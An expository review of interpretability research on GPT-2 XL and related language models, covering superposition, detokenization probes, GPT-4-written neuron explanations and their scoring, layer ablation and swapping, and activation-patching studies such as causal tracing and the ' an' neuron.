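Several such neurons together can still identify one phrase. In Pythia 1B, three neurons in the same layer activated on "social security" and mostly stayed inactive when only one of the two words was present. Each also responded to other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. The study gives similar examples for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3.

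To test whether any three numbers from the layer would have worked as well, the researchers compared the 50 best neurons for each compound with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. In layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, the neurons were better predictors than the mixtures. In BERT's last layer, by contrast, random mixtures looked as meaningful as single units. Usually one to five neurons stood out for a compound, and a long tail of others also scored well.

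These shared neurons are compatible with the dedicated phrase detectors that Voita and colleagues counted in OPT, since a layer can contain both.

### The arithmetic of superposition

Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which is too few to give each token its own, and there are far more phrases than tokens. If a layer represented 100,000 phrases with one neuron per phrase, each neuron would have to serve about 16 phrases, and its activation could not show which of them was present. With three neurons per phrase, each neuron would serve about 47, but the combination of three could identify the phrase.

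A toy case with three neurons and invented activations shows how.

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| prime factors | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| credit card | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every neuron activates more strongly on some other phrase than on "social security", so its top example would suggest the wrong meaning. But the neurons' activations sum to more than 5 only on "social security".

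The code becomes less reliable when phrases share more neurons. If "side effects" produced (3, 3, 0), its sum would be 6, the same as for "social security". Counting neuron 3 twice would solve the problem, because "social security" would then score 8 and no other phrase more than 6. But if two other phrases produced (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3), no choice of weights would make "social security" score highest. The patterns for the other three phrases average (2, 2, 2), which is the pattern for "social security", so at least one of them would always score at least as high.

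The code also fails when features occur together. Suppose a text about astronomy activates neurons 1 and 3 at strength 3. If "credit card" appears in that text, the result is (3, 3, 3), which looks like an especially strong "social security". A topic and a phrase can coincide in this way, though two phrases of the same length can't. Gibson found neurons for topics as early as layer 0 of GPT-2 Small.

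One layer of XL could represent at most about 6.8 million phrases in this way, if each phrase activates three neurons equally and no two phrases share more than one neuron. Adding up the activations of a phrase's three neurons would then give 3 for that phrase and at most 1 for any other. The limit follows because each phrase uses up three of the layer's roughly 20.5 million pairs of neurons. At that limit, every neuron would respond to about 3,200 phrases. The real capacity is bound to be lower, because activations vary with context and later layers receive the 6,400 activations only as a combined vector of 1,600 numbers.

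The Pythia study also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Imagine n features, only one of which can be present at a time, stored as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius r. To detect one of them, a unit takes the dot product with that feature's point and adds a bias b to cancel the response to the neighbouring points. For an output of 1 on the right feature and 0 on its neighbours,

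r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −r² cos(2π/n).

As the number of features grows from five to 100, r² rises from about 1.45 to about 507, and b falls from about −0.45 to about −506. Crowding therefore requires large weights and strongly negative biases. The researchers found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the Pythia models' layers.

The paper presents this only as suggestive evidence. The construction has one detector per feature, whereas superposition in an MLP layer involves fewer neurons than features. Something else may also have produced the same weights. The study did not include GPT-2, but anyone could repeat the measurement on XL's published weights without running the model.

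These results weaken the usual reason for starting feature analysis in the first layers. A probe may show that a layer distinguishes "social security" from "national security", but describing one neuron accurately could still require listing hundreds of unrelated phrases. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover each phrase as a separate direction.

### What happens to the pieces

If early layers combine the pieces of a word, information about the separate pieces may become less important. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, using Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For every layer, they trained probes on 428,000 tokens of mixed text to identify the current token, the next one or one of the previous three from the residual stream.

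They then applied the probes to the last tokens of names in factual prompts, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", and to the last tokens of split words in 500 Wikipedia articles. In the early layers, the probes rapidly lost the ability to identify both the current token and the ones before it. The researchers call this token erasure. The decline was much weaker on other tokens, including those at the beginning or middle of a name.

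Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens. Let a "drop" be the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. At every position in the sequence, they measured the drop for each of the two previous tokens. They also measured how far the last token's information about itself dropped. Then

score = (drops for tokens inside the sequence − drops for tokens outside it) / (1 + 2n).

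In an example with invented values, the probability at the last token of a two-token word drops by 0.8 for that token and by 0.9 for the word's first token. The other three drops are for tokens before the word and are 0.05 each. The score is (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.15) / 5, or 0.31.

In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" and "twists", both split into pieces, had the highest scores. However, the method did poorly at listing the words a model knows. On the Wikipedia articles, it returned about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were split words or names, but it found fewer than 2% of the split words in the text. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names. The researchers point out that Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, and suggest that its stored units are longer expressions such as "gold medalists".

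"Erasure" may also be too strong a word. The probes were trained on ordinary tokens, and the last token of a name could store the same information in a form they had not learned to read. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the training data simply contained too few such names. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) took the vector at the last token of a split word, inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word, and checked whether the model wrote out every piece. This failed at every layer for 22.6% of the words. For the rest, the model could write out every piece from a single vector, so information about the pieces had survived in some form.

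Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-2 XL. They artificially split words that the tokenizer stores whole, then checked how closely the vector at the last piece came to resemble the vector for the intact word. The outcome depended on the split. Llama 2 7B treated "ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced". After "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

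The researchers then trained a probe to predict from an early layer whether a split would succeed. It compared the average vector of the most successful fifth of splits with that of the least successful fifth. Across the 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures overstate how well the probe works, because the test left out the middle 60% of splits, where success is hardest to predict.

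The probe used layer 7 of XL for two-token words, layer 14 for three-token words and layer 17 for four-token words. Activation patching showed that most of the combining was complete by these layers. Someone who studied only layers 0 to 3 would therefore see the beginning of detokenization but miss most of its result.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract a property from the activations, but it doesn't show that any later layer does so. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probes to find neurons that indicated a person's gender and occupation, and whether the person was alive. The model didn't seem to rely heavily on the neurons tested, because removing them one at a time hardly changed its ability to classify people by these properties. The model may have computed the facts earlier, or other neurons may have carried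 the same information.

Removing a neuron that activates on French text raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average in Pythia 70M, and by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B.

The probes for compound words read the neurons directly, whereas later layers read only the residual stream. In Pythia 1B, each layer's 8,192 neurons write to a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, so later layers may not be able to recover the exact sum of the three "social security" neurons. Testing whether the model uses these neurons as a group would require changing all three together and checking whether its predictions after "social security" change. The study does not report such a test.

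## What written explanations of all 307,200 neurons show

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has thought of in advance. Bills and colleagues started from the neurons instead. They had GPT-4 explain each one, then measured how well the explanation predicted the neuron's real activity. This is the largest study of GPT-2 XL's neurons, and its results don't have to be extrapolated from another model.

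### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The researchers ran XL on 64-token excerpts from its training data, recorded every neuron's activations, and gave GPT-4 the excerpts that had activated each neuron most strongly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, reports that GPT-4 received five excerpts per neuron, while Bau Lab's account mentions the top 20 out of 50,000. The excerpts were written as a list, with one token per line and its activation beside it. GPT-4 replied with a phrase. The Decoder's example is a neuron that activates on references to "movies, characters, and entertainment".

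Next, GPT-4 received only the explanation and a text, and estimated the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. To get the simulated activation, the researchers averaged the numbers on the scale, weighting each by the probability GPT-4 gave it. For example, if GPT-4 gave 0 and 10 a probability of one half each, the simulated activation was 5.

The explanation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated activations s:

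score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

where ā and s̄ are the averages. The following table scores two explanations of an invented neuron on six tokens.

| Token (invented values) | Real activation | Simulated from "astronomy words" | Simulated from "the word Universe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universe | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| every | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| galaxy | 2 | 9 | 0 |
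| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "astronomy words", the averages are 2 and 3. The numerator is 72 and the two sums in the denominator are 80 and 108, so the score is 72/√8,640, or 0.77. The narrower explanation scores 0.98, although it misses the weak response to "galaxy". Without "galaxy" in the text, both explanations would have led to the same predictions and score.

The choice of texts therefore strongly affects the score. If "Universe" occurs 200 times in a million tokens, five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain it only about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of cases, a perfect "Universe" detector's activations only fluctuate slightly around zero, and a correct explanation cannot predict those fluctuations. Scoring on random text especially underrates explanations of neurons that detect rare tokens, the kind people expect to find in the first layers. For this reason the researchers also reported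 top-and-random scores, which combine strongly activating excerpts with random ones. Huang and colleagues give the mixture as five of each.

To take a neuron's effects into account, the researchers devised ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while XL processed a text, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. As Bau Lab gives the formula,

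ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))].

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, n is the neuron's activation, s(x) is the simulated activation and μ is the neuron's mean activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows the more they differ. The score averages it over the tokens of each text, and E denotes the average over texts. If fixing the neuron at its mean produces a divergence of 0.010 and using the simulated activations produces 0.004, the score is 0.6. If the two divergences are equal, the score is 0.

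This procedure takes a lot of compute, so nearly all the published scores are correlations, which the researchers found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, in case the explanations were conveying information to GPT-4 in wording that a human reader would not understand.

### Low scores, and lower ones in deeper layers

The average score was about 0.15, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI judged most of these well-explained neurons "not very interesting".

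Scores fell with depth. They also fell as the model being explained got larger, and OpenAI suggests that this may be because later layers are harder to explain. The only single-layer average in Bau Lab's text is 0.147, for layer 10. This is slightly below the network average of 0.151, even though layer 10 is in the first quarter of the network. If both averages use the same scoring and scores never rise with depth, layers 0 to 9 must average at least about 0.17. If layers 11 to 47 averaged 0.12, the first ten layers would average 0.27. Both figures are still low, so XL's early layers may be poorly explained even if they are the best explained in the network.

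Part of the decline may occur because GPT-4 notices some patterns in a list of tokens more easily than others. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of prompting GPT-4. For neuron 541 in layer 5, four of the five explanations mentioned the letters "amy", for example at the end of a word. The fifth was about adjectives that describe texture, perhaps because of words like "creamy". For neuron 674 in layer 42, the explanations ranged from phrases about achievement to spoken idioms to verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions. What a set of phrases has in common is more open to interpretation than a repeated string, which is easy to spot whatever the prompt.

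Early neurons can also respond to patterns broader than a fixed string. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the record of neuron 131 in the fifth layer of "GPT-2", which activates on citations such as a chapter and verse from the Testament of Moses. A description of that neuron has to refer to the citation format, since the titles and numbers can vary.

The average score is low partly because the neurons are hard to explain and partly because GPT-4's explanations are flawed. According to OpenAI, people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but Pichat and colleagues note that human explanations also scored low. GPT-4's explanations were often too broad. Scores improved when GPT-4 was prompted to generate possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them.

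### Comparing GPT-4 with a table of tokens

An explanation such as "words ending in 'amy'" may add little to a list of tokens. To find out how much GPT-4 contributed, the researchers compared its explanations with predictions from each neuron's token lookup table, which ignores context. They also had GPT-4 write explanations from the table's top entries for comparison.

The table's score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. On the text used to build the table, this equals the square root of the share of variance explained by token identity. The invented "Universe" neuron from earlier, for which this share was 88%, would score √0.88, or about 0.94. A neuron that responded only to context would score close to zero.

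Comparing the table with GPT-4 could therefore show whether an explanation scores low because the neuron depends on context or because it responds to too many unrelated tokens for a short phrase to cover. If a neuron in layer 0 activates on six unrelated tokens, the table includes all six and predicts the activations well, while a short phrase probably covers one or two. If the table outscored GPT-4 in the first layers, that would show that the neurons there depend heavily on the current token, but not that they are simple. If GPT-4 outscored the table, context would have to matter.

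Bau Lab plots the comparison against depth, but the accompanying text doesn't identify any layer where the table matches or beats GPT-4, and OpenAI's summary doesn't mention the table. The overall decline in GPT-4's scores doesn't identify such a layer either. It is equally consistent with a layer 0 full of neurons that respond to many unrelated tokens and with one where a few clean token detectors raise an otherwise low average.

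The researchers found neurons that a token table cannot describe. One activates on "had" only in hypothetical statements, and another on "together" only after "get". OpenAI's notes on its data, copied on Ecosyste.ms, link to a list of neuron clusters that GPT-4's explanations describe well but tokens do not. Gibson found that context can matter from the start of the network in GPT-2 Small, so a token table will not necessarily score well even on a layer 0 neuron.

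Pichat and colleagues used the recorded averages to study layers 0 and 1 of XL. For each of the 12,800 neurons, they ranked the 100 tokens with the highest average activations. They then measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of neighbouring tokens in the ranking, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1. It was highest among the most strongly activating tokens, at about 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1.

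A neuron that responds most to "title", "Title" and "titles" would show such a rise, because variants of a word tend to have similar embeddings. But the pattern was weak, with a rank correlation between activation and similarity that averaged only 0.10 in layer 0. The correlation was positive for about three quarters of that layer's neurons and statistically significant for a third. Judging whether the similarities are high or low would also require comparing them with those of random token pairs. And a list of 100 tokens is too long for a neuron that detects one word, because six entries might be relevant and the other 94 might hardly activate it.

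Two technical problems in OpenAI's files affect the search for token detectors. The published token weights include LayerNorm's learned scale but skip the division by the embedding's standard deviation, which is the omission that produced the false "zyx" detector earlier. In August 2023, OpenAI also disclosed that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of GELU. In GPT-2 Small, the median error in the activations was 0.009, and the error exceeded 0.17 in one case in a thousand. An error of 0.17 matters little for a strong activation of 2, but it is as large as the whole range of GELU's negative outputs.

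### Better directions in layer 10

If a layer's features are spread over several neurons, a weighted mixture of neurons, called a direction, might be easier to explain than any single neuron. The researchers searched layer 10 for such directions. They started with a random direction, and GPT-4 explained it and simulated its activations as it would for a neuron. They then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, which they held fixed. Repeating these steps produced directions with an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

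Bau Lab identifies 0.718 as a top-and-random score but does not state how the 0.147 average was calculated. The two figures probably use the same scoring. Bau Lab says 0.718 is better than roughly 98.5% of neurons, so about 1.5% score higher. That fits well with the 0.6% of neurons that score 0.8 or higher, and Huang and colleagues say those scores come from five top and five random excerpts. The 0.147 average is also close to the overall average of 0.151. If 0.147 came from random excerpts alone, part of the gap between the two figures would be due to 0.718 coming from an easier test.

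The comparison favours the directions even with identical scoring, because the procedure adjusted each direction to raise its score, while XL's training fixed the neurons. A search over mixtures of 6,400 neurons may find directions that are easy to describe, and several searches may end at nearly the same direction. The result shows that layer 10 contains some directions that are much easier to describe than its typical neuron, but not that a complete set of such directions would account for what the layer does.

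### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 neurons from the 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. To test an explanation such as "days of the week", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge which ones fit the explanation. In a manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

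On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test strings that fitted its explanation (a precision of 0.64), and the explanation fitted only half of the test strings that activated the neuron (a recall of 0.50). The F1 score averaged 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons, so the explanations contained real information about their neurons.

The errors show what kind of information was missing:

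- A "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and missed days without "on" before them.
- A neuron explained as responding to small or minor changes was about as active on "drastic" and "enormous".
- A neuron for "most" and words of comparison was active in a sentence about "most people" but not in one about "the most talented artist".

Most of the unexplained activations were unrelated to the explanation but often formed a coherent concept of their own, which is what polysemantic neurons would produce.

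A high explanation score did not make such errors less likely. Within the sample, the correlation between the original score and F1 was −0.1. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about half its strings. The error can show up only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random excerpts. If it occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance of that is about 0.5% (1 − 0.999⁵). In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation can get a perfect score.

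The researchers do not report which layers the 300 neurons came from. Early layers are probably overrepresented, since scores fall with depth, but a layer with a low average can still contain many high-scoring neurons. The closest evidence on token detectors is that explanations based on form, such as spelling, had a precision of 78%, compared with 62% for the rest. The criticism is therefore weaker for the kind of explanation expected in the first layers, but it still applies, because 78% is well below the 95% that the OPT study required of a token detector.

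Some of the failures come from the wording. More than 30% of all the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and nobody can say exactly which words are "related to the prefix 'an'". A token table has no such ambiguity. The test may also have been too strict, because it counted any activation above zero. But the recall of 0.50 is still a serious reason to doubt a claim that a neuron activates on "Universe" and on nothing else.

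### Neurons that change the answer

To test how neurons affect XL's output, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that occur in about 80,000 of the explanations. They wrote two tasks for each concept. For example, after "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also", XL should continue with "played". They ranked the neurons in a layer and replaced the activations of the top 1%, 6% or more with those from a second prompt, which in this example has a different verb. They then counted how often XL gave the second prompt's answer.

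The comparison covered three rankings of neurons: one based on GPT-4's explanations and scores, one random, and one based on how closely each neuron's activity followed the relevant tokens in the test prompts. The token ranking was far better than the other two. GPT-4's ranking was about as good as chance on most tasks, with some advantage for numbers. No single neuron was found that could change the answer as predicted on any task.

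In the first layer (layer 0 in this report's numbering), replacing all the neurons had a strong effect, and the 20% that best followed the relevant tokens accounted for 80% of that effect. In the middle and later layers, effects appeared only when the researchers replaced neurons in several consecutive layers together. This supports part of the case for starting near the input, since neurons there that respond to the relevant tokens carry information that XL uses. But 20% of layer 0 is 1,280 neurons, so the result supports claims about large groups. The token ranking also had an advantage over GPT-4's explanations because it used activations from the test prompts.

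### Later explanations of other models

Later work has produced better explanations, but it has not confirmed that scores decline steadily with depth. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they generated 25 candidate descriptions and kept the one that best predicted its activations. They treated positive and negative activations separately because the neurons are gated. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11, then rose. The typical score was near or above 0.5 in most layers, compared with near zero in XL.

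The difference in scores does not mean that Llama's neurons are simpler. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, a larger share of top excerpts than in the XL study, and trained a model to simulate activations. On 100 neurons, their descriptions averaged 0.61 with this simulator and 0.38 with one that used the original method without this training. Human descriptions of the same neurons averaged 0.55 and 0.34. Changing the simulator affected the scores much more than replacing human descriptions with automatic ones.

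These results don't establish why scores fell with depth in XL. Later neurons may really be harder to describe, or GPT-4 may have been worse at describing and simulating them. Repeating the XL study with the newer method would help distinguish between these explanations. At Choi and colleagues' cost of about $0.046 per neuron, this would cost roughly $14,000.

The newer descriptions also concentrate on the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons in Llama that were active on texts with no biblical content. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses such problems by splitting a neuron's description into separate conditions and grouping them into several meanings. Before its refinement step, it listed about five meanings per neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, with a score of 0.453. If neurons in XL's first layers are similar, a single phrase was the wrong way to explain many of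 them.

Neuronpedia still uses a version of OpenAI's original method, which since May 2025 also gives the explaining model the tokens whose scores a neuron raises most. These tokens should help in the last layers but could mislead in layer 0. A stronger explaining model does not remove the ambiguity either. For the first neuron in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia lists two explanations, neither of them scored. GPT-4 Turbo's is about names of people and places, while GPT-5's is about a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals.

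## What happens when early layers are removed or swapped

Probes, written explanations and lists of top examples describe when neurons are active. To find out whether a model's predictions depend on that activity, researchers change it and measure the effect. Deleting layer 0 ruins the predictions of every GPT-2 model, while deleting another layer usually does little damage. But layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL do very little to join words that are split into several tokens, so layer 0 must be indispensable for some other reason.

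### What an intervention can establish

If two neurons in layer 0 are always active together, activation records cannot show which of them the later layers use. Removing one neuron at a time can show this. The rest of the input to the later layers stays the same, so any change in the prediction must come from the missing neuron.

Ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with a constant, tests whether the model needs that output. Activation patching, the kind of replacement that Huang and colleagues made in XL, tests what information the output carries. It copies a component's activation from the run on a source prompt into the run on another prompt. A common measure of the effect is

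share recovered = (d_patched − d_other) / (d_source − d_other),

where d is the model's score for the source prompt's answer minus its score for the other prompt's answer. If d is 3 on the source prompt, −1 on the other prompt and 1 after patching, the component has recovered half of the difference.

Small effects are hard to interpret because later layers sometimes compensate for a missing output. Large effects can also be misleading, as the layer 0 results show.

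### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad and colleagues intervened on every layer of all four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, and measured the effects on a million tokens of the Pile. To delete a layer, they zeroed its output to the residual stream, so the stream passed unchanged to the next layer. To swap two neighbouring layers, they ran the later one first.

They compared the original model's probabilities p with the altered model's probabilities q using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

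KL = Σ_t p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t)).

This measure is zero when the two models' predictions agree exactly. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the altered one gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. Lad and colleagues also counted how often the most likely next token stayed the same.

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining after layers were deleted or swapped. Individual middle layers hardly seemed to matter, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that neighbouring layers do partly overlapping work and that their exact order matters little.

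The first layer was the main exception, because deleting it or swapping it with the second was catastrophic in every model, regardless of size or family. The altered models spread their probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

The paper plots the results for XL without listing a value for each layer, so it gives no exact percentage for layer 0. It does give some reasons why removing or swapping XL's other layers does so little damage. In XL and Pythia 1.4B, a swapped layer still added nearly the same vector as it did in its usual place. The changes from layer to layer were smoother in XL, which Lad and colleagues attribute to its larger number of layers and perhaps to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. A model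 with 48 layers can make its changes in smaller steps, so losing one step does less damage. For the same reason, a small effect from deleting layer 20 of XL would be poor evidence that layer 20 does nothing.

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages. The first is detokenization. The model then builds features of the text, turns them into candidate predictions, and removes what is irrelevant to the choice. For the second stage, they trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked around the middle, in XL as in other models. The NeurIPS version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), calls the four stages a hypothesis.

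"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?" lists extreme sensitivity to deletion and swapping as a sign of detokenization. It also describes attention heads that seem to combine the tokens of a word, including one in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B. At the end of a word split into four tokens, such as "refurbishments", this head attends most strongly to the word's first token. It does not do this when the last four tokens are separate words. But a head in layer 2 cannot explain why layer 0 is so important.

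### Does layer 0 extend the embedding?

Lad and colleagues infer that layer 0, unlike an ordinary layer, completes the embedding by converting each token's vector into the form that the rest of the network uses. On this view, the conversion depends only on the current token, and without it the later layers do not get the token's identity in a form they can use.

Layer 0 of GPT-2 depends on more than the current token, as Gibson's context-sensitive neurons in GPT-2 Small show. In Pythia, the layer 0 MLP depends only on the current token, but the first attention layer still adds information from earlier tokens.

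Deleting layer 0 leaves the token's full embedding in the residual stream, and layer 1 receives it directly. If the later layers fail, it must be because they cannot make good use of a raw embedding. Lad and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they write that the deletion throws the rest of the network "off distribution", meaning that the later layers get inputs unlike any they received during training.

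This leaves two possible sources of damage. Layer 0 may supply information about the token that later layers need. Or later layers may be adjusted to something that layer 0 adds to every token, and malfunction without it, even if it carries no information.

An invented example separates the two. Suppose layer 0 adds 10 to one number in the residual stream on almost every token, but only 8 on "Universe". A neuron in a later layer subtracts this number from 10 and applies GELU. (The example ignores LayerNorm.)

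| Intervention | Activation on "Universe" | Activation on other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 0 |
| Replace layer 0's output with its average | about 0 | about 0 |
| Replace layer 0's output with zero | 10 | 10 |

Either replacement removes the information about "Universe". But setting the output to zero also raises the neuron's activation to about five times its normal maximum, and the neuron adds its output vector at full strength on every token. A researcher who saw only the resulting damage would greatly overestimate how much the model had relied on the information.

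Lad and colleagues used zeros so that each deletion would match the corresponding swap. Repeating the deletions with averages would show how much of the damage remains when later layers receive more normal inputs. The flat predictions alone do not show whether missing information or abnormal inputs caused the damage. A model that had lost every input token but otherwise worked well would predict tokens according to how common they are, which also spreads the probability widely. If GPT-2 XL's predictions after a deletion were much flatter than that, close to the 15.6 bits of entropy of a uniform guess among 50,257 tokens, missing information could not be the whole explanation.

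Swapping layers 0 and 1 is more informative than removing one of them, because every component still runs. Layer 0 still receives the embedding, along with whatever layer 1 has added, yet the model fails. The problem therefore seems to lie largely in the form of the vectors. Layer 1 may not work properly on raw embeddings, or layer 0 may not work properly on anything else. This fits the idea that layer 0 is a converter, but it also means that we can learn little from the size of the damage about what layer 0's neurons represent.

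Nanda has suggested that GPT-2 needs a converter because it uses the same token table for input and output, and vectors suited to one task may be poorly suited to the other. The first MLP could make up for this by producing a version of each token that later layers find easier to use. He offers this as a guess about GPT-2 Small, with only suggestive evidence. Pythia has separate tables but is just as sensitive to losing its first layer, so a shared table cannot be the general cause, though it may add to the need for a converter in GPT-2.

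### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

Activation patching avoids much of the problem with deletion because every activation it inserts comes from a normal run of the model. A small experiment on GPT-2 Large, published in 2023, used this method and found that layer 0 played an important role. It also traced half of a prediction to a single neuron near the end of the network.

The team wanted to know how the model predicts " a" or " an" before it has produced the word that follows. They could not find a suitable prompt for GPT-2 Small, so they switched to GPT-2 Large. On a prompt about picking an apple, Large gave " an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", it gave " a" a higher probability than " an". They then copied activations from the "apple" run into the "lemon" run, one layer at a time.

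The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0's MLP mattered at the position of the fruit, the only place where the tokens differed. Replacing its output there with the output for "apple" moved the prediction towards " an", even though the embedding was still the one for "lemon". Later layers must therefore get at least part of the token's identity from this output. The swap isn't perfectly natural either, since a "lemon" embedding never normally occurs with an "apple" output, but it disturbs the model much less than deleting a whole layer at every position.

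The best evidence of this kind for XL comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that replacing the activations of all the layer 0 neurons strongly affects the answer. So layer 0 of XL carries information about tokens that the model uses, however much of the damage from deleting the layer comes from unusual inputs. The experiment on Large also found an effect from layer 0's attention. The team could not explain this effect, and attention should matter little in a layer that only extends the embedding.

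The other MLP, in layer 31, acts much later. Attention in layer 26 first moves information about the apple to the position where the model predicts the next token. Patching the layer 31 MLP recovers 49% of the difference between the scores of " an" and " a". Patching only neuron 892 of that MLP recovers 50%, so the other 5,119 neurons together make no positive contribution.

The neuron's output weights explain most of this. Their dot product with the embedding of " an" is higher than with any other token's embedding, and no other neuron in the model matches " an" as closely. Whenever the neuron is active, it directly raises the score of " an". On about 10 million tokens of the Pile, " an" was the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, though the relationship was noisy at lower activations. At the highest activations, " an" was the top prediction 100% of the time.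 Other neurons also promote " an", and this neuron promotes related tokens such as " An".

Few claims about a single GPT-2 neuron are supported by a patching experiment, the weights and a large sample of text, as the claim about the " an" neuron is. But the patching result comes from one prompt, and " an" was the model's top prediction only about 1,500 times in a sample where the token occurred 12,000 times. A similar search for a neuron that predicts " though" found one in layer 28 that also predicts " however".

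The work was easier because only four layers follow the neuron. No comparable result exists for a neuron in layer 0 of any GPT-2 model.

### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

The best-known patching experiment on XL is about facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the method, which they call causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which XL should continue with "Seattle":

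1. In a normal run, the researchers record every activation.
2. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. They repeat the corrupted run but restore the normal residual stream at one position after one layer, and measure how much of the probability returns.

Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. When the researchers separately restored MLP and attention outputs in groups of neighbouring layers, the MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that token. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject once the model has processed the subject's last token.

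The experiment cannot show that the first layers are unimportant for facts. Noise affects every token of the subject. Just after layer 0, the uncorrupted vector at "Needle" contains a good deal about "Needle" and probably little about "Space". Restoring it cannot bring back the full name, because the later layers have to get the rest from positions that are still corrupted. After layer 15, the same position may contain the whole name along with facts about the subject. Some of the rise between the two layers could therefore come from putting the name together, which takes longer in XL than in most models.

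### Joining two pieces of a word in Llama 2

Busigin and Pinter designed their experiments to observe this process directly. Their main measure, canonicity, compares each artificially split word with the same word intact. It is the cosine similarity

canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole),

where h_whole is the residual stream at the intact word and h_split is the residual stream at the last piece of the split word. They measured both after the second-to-last layer, which is layer 30 in Llama 2 7B and would be layer 46 in XL. A value near 1 means that the model has ended up with nearly the same representation either way.

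Canonicity also predicts whether a split word leads to the same top prediction as the intact word. In Llama 2, this happened 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. The successful splits are not always the ones a linguist would choose. For "shown", "sh" plus "own" scored 0.96, while "show" plus "n" scored 0.29.

To separate the roles of attention and the MLP, the researchers compared a successful split with an unsuccessful one that shared a piece. "Poor", split as "po" plus "or", has a canonicity of 0.91, while "error", split as "err" plus "or", has 0.48. Both runs start with the same embedding at the last position, that of "or". Any later difference between them at that position must come from the first piece, and only attention can move that information between positions.

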